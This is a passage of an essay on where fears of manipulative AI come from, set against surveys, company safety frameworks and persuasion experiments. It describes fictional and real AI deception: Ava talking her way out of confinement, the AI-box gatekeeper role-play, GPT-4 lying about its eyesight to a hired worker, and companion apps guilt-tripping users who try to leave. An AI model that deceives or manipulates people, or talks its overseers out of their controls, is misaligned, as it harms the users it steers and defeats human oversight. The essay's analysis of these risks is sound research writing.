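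In a more recent American survey, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), people rated how concerned they were about eight possible results of AI. They were most worried that somebody could use realistic fake photos and audio to manipulate an election. Almost 40 per cent were "extremely concerned" about this and another 18 per cent "very concerned". Their second greatest concern was that AI-generated calls or messages could manipulate people into giving up personal information, with just over half very or extremely concerned. Only 32 per cent were that concerned about robots providing health care.

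Surveys do not show that people now fear manipulation more than losing their jobs. They list different worries, and how worried people seem depends partly on the list. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* also warns that "AI" is a shifting concept, which makes answers from different years hard to compare. Misinformation is hard to separate from manipulation too, since a fake recording of a candidate is both. On loss of control, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) sums up earlier research as showing that most people worry more about concrete matters such as jobs than about threats to human existence. That fits American figures from 2020, when 51 per cent thought AI could replace human jobs and 19 per cent thought it could take over the world.

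The two main worries in the American survey also differ from the fears in most of these stories. Both could involve a person using AI to trick other people, and the AI needn't want anything or be especially clever. The Omegas do something like this with their news channels, but Ava works for herself. A person can be extremely worried about fake recordings and still find the plot of *Ex Machina* absurd.

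### Where else the fear could come from

People had other reasons to worry about manipulation before they talked to a chatbot. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users to target political advertising. Cave and colleagues cite an official statement about the case when they write that misplaced trust in AI has already exposed people to manipulation. Nader and colleagues list digital manipulation among the concerns that kept coming up in surveys from 2019 and 2020.

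The Cambridge Analytica scandal explains some details of the polls better than the films do. The main worries in the 2025 survey are elections and personal data, and the scandal was about both. *Ex Machina* has no election, and although *Life 3.0* does, far more people heard about Facebook than about the Omegas. Cambridge Analytica's advertisements may not have changed many votes, since campaign advertising seldom does, but the attempt could still frighten people.

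Fiction and news about social media also overlap. Nader and colleagues mention *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a popular documentary about how technology companies hold people's attention. In its acted scenes, one actor plays three versions of an algorithm discussing how to keep a teenage boy looking at his phone. A viewer who remembers those scenes has learned about manipulation from a story and a documentary at once, and may not be able to say which was more persuasive.

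Fake recordings have also been used in real life. In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received phone calls in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Anyone who heard about the calls had a good reason to give the answers in the 2025 survey, even without having seen any film.

Using chatbots seems to have changed people's worries about AI, though not always in the same direction. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students before ChatGPT came out and a different 30 afterwards. More of the second group based their expectations on their own experience, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Some thought the chatbots showed how exaggerated the films were, while others wondered what would come next if a machine could already converse so well. Because the two groups were different people, some of the change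 may have nothing to do with chatbots. In a 2020 University of Delaware survey, 63 per cent of Americans who used voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa supported developing AI, against 51 per cent of those who didn't. Using an assistant may have reassured them, but people who distrust AI are also less likely to use one.

People also hear alarming stories about real AI systems. In 2024 Yuval Noah Harari told an American television audience that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a human worker online to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Harari concluded that AI could already manipulate people, and one of the hosts called the example terrifying. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) points out that Harari left out the researchers' help. They had told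 the model to hire somebody, given it an account and a false name, and helped it when it lost track of the task.

The model still made up the excuse about its eyesight, which is the part of the story most relevant to manipulation. But Harari makes it sound as though the model came up with the whole plan, as Ava does. Quanta Magazine blames AI companies for encouraging such stories because they make the products seem powerful. OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 left out the researchers' help, though this doesn't show that the omission was deliberate. An anecdote like this may frighten people more than a film does, because they have good reason to think it happened.

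## What experts took from the stories and put into them

AI researchers see the same films as everyone else, and a few of them write the books that film-makers read. An expert's prediction of superhuman persuasion is no better supported than the story of *Ex Machina* if the film is the reason for it. But if Garland got the idea from experts, the film is a popular version of an argument that people can check.

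### The book behind *Ex Machina*

In Engadget's *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI* (2015), Garland traces the film to a very long argument with a friend interested in neuroscience, who thought machines would never be sentient in the way people are. Garland disagreed by instinct but didn't know enough to answer, so he read as much as he could, including writers on the other side such as the physicist Roger Penrose. One of the books was *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Garland struggled with it, but liked its argument against bringing metaphysics into questions about the mind, because that seemed to remove an obstacle to conscious machines. The idea for *Ex Machina* came to him while he was reading in South Africa, where he was preparing to shoot *Dredd*.

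Garland wrote the script and emailed Shanahan out of the blue. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), Shanahan recalls that the script was about 95 per cent done when he first saw it. He corrected a few phrases and met Garland several times during filming, but isn't sure he was ever officially the scientific adviser. He had no say in how Caleb's test unfolds over the week. When the film came out, Shanahan told Colin Smith in an interview for Imperial that he had influenced it mainly through his book, before the screenplay existed.

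After seeing an early cut, Shanahan advised Garland to remove the smile Ava gives when nobody is watching, because he thought it was too human. Garland kept it, and he regards it as the answer to the test. He did let Shanahan put real code in one window of the computer screen shown while Caleb is reprogramming the locks. The code calculates prime numbers and uses them to print the ISBN of Shanahan's book. Viewers found it within about a day of the film reaching pirate sites, and some criticised Shanahan's programming style.

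One idea in the book may have more to do with manipulation than any of this. Shanahan takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein the point that people treat anyone who behaves like a fellow creature as one, without first studying their behaviour and concluding that they are conscious. Caleb does the same with Ava, and Shanahan would like to think that this came from his book. It helps to explain why Caleb is so easy to win over. His belief grows while he is talking to her, and he might notice a gap in the evidence if he had to reason his way to it. Ava's flirting, her power cuts and her escape seem to be Garland's own ideas.

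The film in turn influenced Shanahan, who admired Nathan's idea of letting Caleb see that Ava is a robot and named it the "Garland test". Garland had written Nathan's speech about it to answer an objection from someone who checked the script, so the idea may have passed from one expert to another through the film.

### Did Garland know about the AI box?

In *Ex Machina*, a machine behind glass talks to a man until he helps it escape. The plot is so similar to Yudkowsky's role-play that the film seems likely to have borrowed from it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can't have been the source, because it came out a year after filming began in July 2013. Barrat's book, which includes the Busy Child, came out three months after filming began.

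The AI-box experiment is harder to rule out as an influence on Ex Machina. Yudkowsky's page had been online since 2002, and Garland told Engadget that he would read pretty much everything he could about AI. But when he explains the film's origins, he talks about Shanahan, Penrose and his childhood computer, and doesn't mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

The plots also differ in details that Garland would probably have kept if he had borrowed the idea. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper is the only one who can open the box and spends two hours being asked to. Caleb can't let Ava out when he arrives, and she doesn't ask for his help until he has already changed the locks. A captive who manipulates a visitor is also an old character type that doesn't depend on computer science. In *The Silence of the Lambs* (1991), Hannibal Lecter sits behind glass and makes a young FBI trainee share childhood memories in exchange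 for his help, much as Ava complains that Caleb is learning about her while she learns nothing about him. Garland most likely came up with the situation on his own.

He has never used the film to argue that AI should be stopped. He told Popular Science that it might be right to be alarmist about strong AI, but not to the point of giving up on it. He compared it to nuclear power, which people have so far survived through checks and balances. He also admitted to Engadget that *Ex Machina* may not help public understanding, because it encourages people to expect humanlike machines.

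### Scientists at the cinema

In *Life 3.0* the expert and the storyteller are the same person, Tegmark. He credits Bostrom and Omohundro with the argument about why a machine would want to escape, and he made up Steve, Fred and the Omegas to illustrate it. Three years earlier he had co-written the best-known article linking a film to the danger of superintelligence.

That article appeared in The Independent on 1 May 2014, while *Transcendence* was in cinemas. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Tegmark wrote it with Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) begin with the film and warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They imagine machines beating the financial markets, inventing more than human researchers can, "out-manipulating human leaders" and designing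 weapons that humans cannot understand.

The authors used *Transcendence* as an occasion to write the article, but there is little sign that their ideas came from the film. They say that events might go differently from its plot, and credit the idea of machines repeatedly improving themselves to the mathematician Irving Good, who published it in 1965. Moss (2014), announcing the article on a Cambridge University website, notes that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all on the advisory board of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they already knew the subject. The centre's own notice (CSER) gives another version of the headline, which starts with "Transcending Complacency", evidently a pun on the film's title.

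The phrase about human leaders doesn't fit the film well either. Depp's character wins over his widow and controls his patients, but he doesn't outwit presidents. The list is much closer to *Life 3.0*, where the Omegas consider the stock market, sell inventions that no human could have made and choose which politicians will win. Tegmark also notes that a less patient chief executive could have asked for incomprehensible weapons. It isn't clear from the article who wrote the sentence containing the list, but Tegmark had signed his name to most of the Omegas' plan by 2014.

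The authors had a practical reason to mention a blockbuster, since they wanted more research on AI risk and newspapers like a topical opening. But readers may remember the film and forget Good. Russell has tried to avoid this. According to the journalist Danny Fortson, he refuses interviews unless the publication agrees not to illustrate them with a Terminator. Yet in 2017 Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a short film released with the Future of Life Institute, in which tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress. He seems to object mainly to using the wrong story. *Slaughterbots* is about people misusing machines that needn't be clever, and the attacks don't depend on persuading anyone.

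### What researchers read

Few people have systematically asked AI researchers how fiction has affected their work. Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty of them in Britain for *What AI researchers read*, which they call a pilot study. They found that literature plays a part in what researchers study and in how they choose a career, form a community, communicate with the public, think about ethics, and imagine the societies their research might lead to.

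Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, says that claims that a story directly inspired an invention are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say. His fiction did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying, without success, to design a space elevator.

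The examples from the interviews are more modest. One researcher became an expert in cognitive robotics partly because of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Another, who works on computers that respond to emotion, said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. A third was working on network technology when *Neuromancer* came out. The AI in that novel is a master manipulator, but he remembered that the book made him want a cooler interface.

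These are only twenty people's memories of their leisure reading, but they suggest that fiction affects who goes into AI and what they chat about at work more than it affects their technical conclusions. If so, fiction could influence expert opinion by attracting people who already find thinking machines exciting or frightening, even if no story changes an expert's mind.

Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from computing, social science, the humanities and other fields in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). They asked which stories dominate public discussion of AI and which are missing. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* most often, then HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Ex Machina* was among several others that came up, and the complaint about it was that its robots were sexualised.

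One scholar in the arts and humanities said the books by Tegmark and Bostrom have "wonderful stories" that make the danger from a superintelligence very easy to talk about, but added that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. The warning applies to experts as well as the public, because a danger with a memorable plot is easier to teach, explain to a journalist and raise at a conference than one that has to be explained with data.

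But most of these scholars had resisted the plots, and almost all of them said superintelligence belonged in fiction. One scientist called the idea that AI systems could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", because no such system had a wide scope. That remark, made more than two years before ChatGPT, has aged badly. Films may also mislead experts into dismissing too much, since someone tired of being asked about the Terminator may come to treat every claim that sounds like a film as false. Hawking and his co-authors warned about this mistake.

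When the scholars did worry about manipulation, they mostly had companies in mind. Several mentioned the Cambridge Analytica scandal and documentaries about it, and others said that the big technology firms tell stories about AI to sell it. Chubb and colleagues note that they studied what a group of insiders believed about AI stories, not the stories themselves. They didn't ask what had shaped the scholars' own views.

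Harari, in his review of *Life 3.0*, was one of the few prominent commentators to discuss persuasion in response to one of these works. He thought the danger came from much cruder machines, so he didn't take the Omegas as a model. Altman's one-word reference to *Her* in 2024 is better known, but he was advertising a voice and made no claim about how many people it could persuade.

### Altman's prediction

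On 25 October 2023, Altman wrote on social media that AI would probably become a superhuman persuader "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that the results might be very strange. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, showing 3.7 million views. Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

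Altman mentions no film or book in his post. He expected AI to become persuasive before it became generally intelligent, whereas in Tegmark's and Bostrom's accounts the machine improves its general intelligence first and picks up social skills afterwards. The closest fictional parallel is *Avogadro Corp*, where a program written to make email convincing runs a company before it is good at much else, but nothing connects Altman's post with that novel.

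He gave no reasons in the post. As head of OpenAI, he could see models that outsiders couldn't, which is a reason to take him seriously. But he also sells those models, and warning that they may soon be irresistible could also help advertise them.

Two years later, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025 with the economist Tyler Cowen. Accidental persuasion makes a poor thriller because it has no deliberate manipulator like Ava. *Her* comes closest, since Samantha changes the lives of hundreds of people without planning to.

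In the same conversation Altman described the kind of trust that the Omegas spend about two years building. He said that people consistently named ChatGPT the product they trusted most from a big technology company, even when it made far more mistakes, and that about a tenth of the world would use it that week. He thought users trusted it because they pay for it and believe it tries to give them the best answer. He said that taking money to recommend a worse hotel over a better one would probably be catastrophic for that relationship. The Omegas face the same danger, so they keep their ownership secret. Altman's argument gives a company a good reason not to steer its users if they would find out.

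### What the companies wrote into their rules

Altman's company, OpenAI, treated persuasion as a possible catastrophe for a little over a year. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it will handle severe risks from its models, first appeared in December 2023 with persuasion as one of four categories to track. A model would count as a high risk if it could sway people about as well as a world-class politician or celebrity, enough, for instance, to change an election result. It would count as a critical risk if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

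OpenAI's high level for persuasion is roughly what Prometheus does for the Omegas, and its critical level is roughly what an AI would need to get past a determined gatekeeper. OpenAI didn't say it had either in mind. Anyone who grades persuasion by the damage it could do will probably think first of elections, and then of people who can be talked into anything.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its framework. It said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that under the earlier rules the company would not have released any model that posed more than a medium risk. A high score for persuasion would therefore have stopped a release.

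The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the removal of persuasion was the one big change he was definitely not okay with. Its inclusion had been among the things he liked best about the first version, and the new one didn't list it among the risks to research. He thinks OpenAI sees persuasion as an ordinary harm that can be undone afterwards, and he doubts that it will stay that way. His objection is strongest for cases like Ava's in *Ex Machina*. A ban on political campaigning can stop a consultant who subscribes to ChatGPT, but it doesn't restrain a model that manipulates an employee for its own ends.

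Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its own Frontier Safety Framework as a Critical Capability Level, a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company took precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. Staff at both companies have presumably seen the same films, so the films can't explain why one company removed the risk and the other added it.

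The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the category and explains how the company picks its thresholds. Staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then ask what minimum set of abilities the model would need to cause it. They draw on early research, the company's own lists of risks and outside experts. This is a little like what Tegmark does when he writes a scenario and invites readers to find flaws in it, though Google's staff don't need to invent a named victim.

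Google's framework classes manipulation as misuse, meaning people using a model to do harm. A model that pursues its own aims falls under misalignment, where the company watches for stealth and for the model's awareness of its situation. This separates the two plots Tegmark tells about Prometheus. A propagandist using Google's model is a manipulation risk, while a model that deceives its keepers is mainly a misalignment risk, even if it deceives them by charming them.

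Google's rules on manipulation would not stop the Omegas. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google requires safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders, but not for use inside the company. It also requires security to prevent theft, but the Omegas neither steal Prometheus nor release it. They are employees acting with their chief executive's approval. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, makes the related criticism that the framework relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

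In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" when it presented a study of how to measure manipulation. The researchers record what people think about a subject, then randomly assign them to use no AI, talk to a model that is not explicitly told to steer them, or talk to one that is. Afterwards the researchers measure what people believe and do.

Companies also have trouble deciding which influence to forbid. The Birmingham page quotes Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, on persuading people to drop bad habits or eat better, and presents this as an example of good manipulation. A machine that gave people sound reasons to eat better wouldn't be manipulating them, but one that exploited their shame about their weight would be, even if their diet improved.

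### Did the field inherit a plot?

Some sceptics suspect that researchers absorbed a story about machines rising up and found arguments for it later. One scholar whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed traced the fear past Frankenstein to Talos, the metal giant of Greek myth, and called it a Western preoccupation that people in Japan don't share. If people feared artificial servants thousands of years before any existed, the fear can't have come from studying computers.

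Researchers can reply that their arguments are older than the films. Good made his in 1965 and Yudkowsky wrote his dialogue about the gatekeeper in 2002, so *Ex Machina* can't have inspired either.

That rules out *Ex Machina* as the source, but not science fiction in general. Good wrote in 1965 that it was curious how seldom people outside science fiction raised the problem of controlling such a machine. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as did Minsky. Ratcliffe's *Artificial Intelligence with a Consciousness* compares Minsky to Shanahan. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake people, was a novelist. Researchers and storytellers have borrowed from each other for at least sixty years, and it is probably impossible to find out who started it.

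Whether an idea about AI came from fiction also matters less than the sceptics suppose. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists believe in the ring because of how benzene behaves, and nobody counts the dream against it. An idea about AI that began in a novel should likewise be judged on the evidence for it.

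The source of the idea matters when counting the experts who hold it. If twenty researchers expect superhuman persuasion because they all read the same novel at fifteen, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, but it would count for much more if each had studied the question separately. The interviews with AI researchers give some grounds for this worry, because fiction drew some of them into the field. But the scholars interviewed in 2020 knew the same films and mostly thought superintelligence was a fantasy, so knowing the same science fiction doesn't lead everyone to the same forecast.

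The experts' version of AI persuasion looks very different from the plots, and the sceptics would need to explain why. Altman expects AI to become persuasive early and perhaps do damage by accident. OpenAI wrote rules about election campaigns, and Google set a threshold for people misusing its models. The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a likelier source for most of this than Ava, the robot in Ex Machina.

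## How the stories compare with real AI systems

When Garland and Tegmark wrote their stories, no machine could converse well enough for anyone to test whether it could persuade people. That changed with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, AI systems that learn to write by predicting text. Researchers have had such models argue with about a hundred thousand people, and have also studied whether the models will lie or make threats when that would help them finish a task.

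### Talking one person round

Ava in *Ex Machina* and Steve's simulated wife in *Life 3.0* each manipulate one man in private conversation. The most similar experiments pair a volunteer with either an AI or a human persuader and compare how persuasive each is.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 people. Most of them took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some quiz-takers worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The researchers told these partners to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz-taker.

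Quiz takers went along with Claude 68 per cent of the time and with human partners 60 per cent. The gap was wider when the partner argued for the wrong answer, at 46 per cent for Claude and 35 per cent for humans. Quiz takers got 70 per cent of the questions right when working alone, 62 per cent when a human was trying to mislead them, and 55 per cent when Claude was.

Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about a point with each question, mainly because people stopped following its bad advice. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they went along with Claude 61 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. Rejecting a human's false argument made no such difference. This counts against the idea that an AI could keep up a deception for as long as Ava does, since it would have many chances to slip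 up over a week.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. But its search for studies ended in May 2025. Four of the seven studies had people read a single message instead of holding a conversation, and three of those four used messages from versions of GPT-3, which is very old by the field's standards.

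The newest comparison is much less favorable to humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for people who could persuade better than an AI. They held a persuasion tournament for 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. These three groups and several AI models then held typed conversations with strangers about British policy. The strangers rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

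| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies, which included everyone except the canvassers, reliably did better than the AI's average. In a separate test, strangers could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about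 21p.

In typed conversation with strangers, AI now seems to be a superhuman persuader in the ordinary sense, though that standard normally applies when both sides have equal time. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and sent them almost instantly, while coached debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared.

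The AI won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. The conversations contain no sign of the "human root password" that Yudkowsky joked about. Speed seems to be the superhuman quality that matters here, and it is the only one that a screenwriter can easily give a character.

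People also risk nothing by changing their minds about a government policy in a survey, whereas a gatekeeper could lose a job and possibly endanger the world. None of these experiments asked anyone to break a rule they had promised to keep. Still, the AI's results were impressive. Of the people who initially opposed a statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The researchers point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they hired.

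### Does it help to know the victim?

Nathan chooses Caleb by reading his search history, and Prometheus studies Steve's marriage before it speaks to him. Both plots suggest that personal information makes an AI far more persuasive.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to confirm this. They had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would come to agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human who didn't have it. Without the information, GPT-4 wasn't clearly more persuasive than a human. Human opponents did no better when they had it.

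The crucial comparison is between GPT-4 with the personal details and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a statistically significant difference, but the calculation was wrong. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected it in *Author Correction*. A difference this large would turn up by chance about 7 per cent of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the personal details helped.

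*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tailoring a conversation to the person makes AI slightly more persuasive. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the conversation, including training a model on people's earlier opinions and demographic details. On average, tailoring added less than half a point to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

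These results are evidence against the fear, inspired by Cambridge Analytica, that a machine could use your age and politics to find the perfect slogan for you. They are weaker evidence against Tegmark's story, in which Prometheus uses what it has learned about Steve to impersonate his late wife, rather than to adjust an argument. No ethics committee would let a researcher try that on a widower. Knowing that Steve is bereaved also helps Prometheus mainly by letting it choose him as a target, whereas the experiments took whoever signed up.

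### From one conversation to an election

The Omegas in *Life 3.0* want to change opinion across whole countries, so they need to reach many people as well as persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something like a small version of their plan. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters get used to it by using it for everyday tasks for four weeks. Then, for eight weeks, some people's chatbots quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other people used an unmodified chatbot, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

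The single open conversation changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed it by about one point, too little to distinguish from zero, though it had a small effect on a broader measure of opinion.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. People who were more likely to provide these opportunities saw more of its arguments but didn't change their minds any more than the rest. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less keen to go on using it.

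The Omegas choose what their television channels show, so they can put a documentary about an old war in front of millions of people, whereas a chatbot discusses the war only if somebody brings it up. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about one in 200 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in about one in 10,000.

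To see how much this could matter in an actual vote, suppose a million voters are evenly split in a referendum, and one side's chatbot holds a full, open conversation with 50,000 people who would otherwise vote the other way. This reach is a generous assumption, because few people would choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a campaign's chatbot. If 21 in every 100 change sides, one side loses 10,500 votes and the other gains them, so the margin moves by 21,000 votes, or 2.1 percentage points.

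But persuasion fades. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 per cent of its original size. The table assumes that the effect on votes would fade at the same rate as the effect on these opinions. Its last row assumes that half of all voters use the same assistant, which argues covertly until polling day, and that half of those users would otherwise vote the other way.

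| Type of persuasion | Opponents reached | Effect per 100 people | Share left on polling day | Votes changed | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, on polling day | 50,000 | 21 | 100% | 10,500 | 2.1 points |
| Open, a month before | 50,000 | 21 | 40% | 4,200 | 0.8 points |
| Open, ten months before | 50,000 | 21 | 15% | 1,575 | 0.3 points |
| Covert, until polling day | 250,000 | 1 | 100% | 2,500 | 0.5 points |

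Any of these could decide a very close referendum, though the last row depends on an effect that may be zero. None would come close to producing a landslide. To turn an even split into 60–40, the campaign would have to convert 100,000 people. If it talked to them a month before the vote, it would need about 1.2 million conversations, and there are only a million voters. The other side might have a chatbot too. In contests between candidates, where most people vote for their party, the effects would probably be smaller.

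The experiments also suggest that the Omegas would not keep their monopoly on persuasion for long, because rivals would be able to buy a similar system fairly soon. In the 2025 study, the researchers took a small model that anybody can download and run on a laptop, had it write at least 12 versions of each reply, and used a second model to pick the version most likely to change the person's mind. This raised its effect from about six points to about nine, matching a leading commercial model from the previous year.

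The Omegas' channels broadcast only true stories, but only 81 per cent of the real models' claims in the 2025 study were accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Lying itself doesn't seem to help, because another model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. The errors seem to come from packing in as many claims as possible, so a machine that could produce true claims just as quickly might be just as persuasive. People in the 2026 study were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making false claims.

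Shopping may be easier to influence than voting, as Harari's joke about an "apocalypse by shopping" suggests. In the experiment behind *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose among books, some of them sponsored. A fifth would have picked a sponsored book by chance, and 22 per cent did in the least effective condition. When a chatbot actively promoted those books, 61 per cent did. Unlike a voter, someone choosing a book in a chat hears from only one seller and has no party loyalty to rely on.

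### People who get attached

Millions of people now use chatbots designed as friends or partners, and some clearly grow fond of them, although most Americans in one 2020 survey said they could never develop affection for an AI. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises earlier interviews in which users of one such app, Replika, said it gave them emotional support and companionship and that they felt it understood them. Another study it cites found that distressed and isolated people could form attachments to the app when it made them feel secure.

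Psychologists disagree about what to call this. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that researchers who reviewed 12 studies accept that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but found too little evidence that these are attachments in the strict psychological sense or a distinct kind of addiction. Attachment in the looser sense that fits *Her* is easier to find. Theodore panics when Samantha goes offline for an upgrade, and Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which some users grieved when a company updated their companion's personality.

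Some companions also behave a little like Ava. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their companions often expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. When another woman's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. A kind friend might say the same, and it is much milder than Ava's warning that Caleb shouldn't trust anything Nathan says, but the companion is still siding with the user against her parents.

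The evidence of manipulation is stronger when people try to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit which found that five of six major companion apps used emotional tactics when a user said goodbye. They made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or wrote as if they were physically holding the user back. These tactics kept people talking for longer. They fit the usual definition of manipulation because they exploit a reluctance to seem rude instead of giving the user a good reason to stay. In *Her*, Samantha breaks Theodore's heart by leaving him, whereas these apps try to stop the user from leaving.

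Companies that sell chatbot apps benefit from longer conversations, and as far as anyone knows, the apps themselves are not plotting anything. That makes Elements Software, the company behind Samantha in *Her*, a better fictional model for the problem than Ava in *Ex Machina*.

It is harder to establish whether such relationships harm people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But nearly two thirds of the original group dropped out, and people who are becoming lonelier for other reasons may turn to a chatbot. *The User-In-Context Framework* also describes a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the type of conversation and the use of text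 or voice both affected how dependent people became. Those who already trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it grew more dependent than others.

In the stories, attachment matters because it gets people to act, for example by reprogramming a lock or carrying in a laptop. Hardly anyone has tested whether attachment to real AI systems has this effect. In the covert persuasion experiment, people who trusted the chatbot at the outset changed their opinions somewhat more than those who didn't, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and trusting a useful assistant for a month is very different from loving one. Users who grieve over an update might well do a companion a small favour, but nobody can tell from the present evidence how many would do something dangerous for it.

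### Lying and threatening to finish a task

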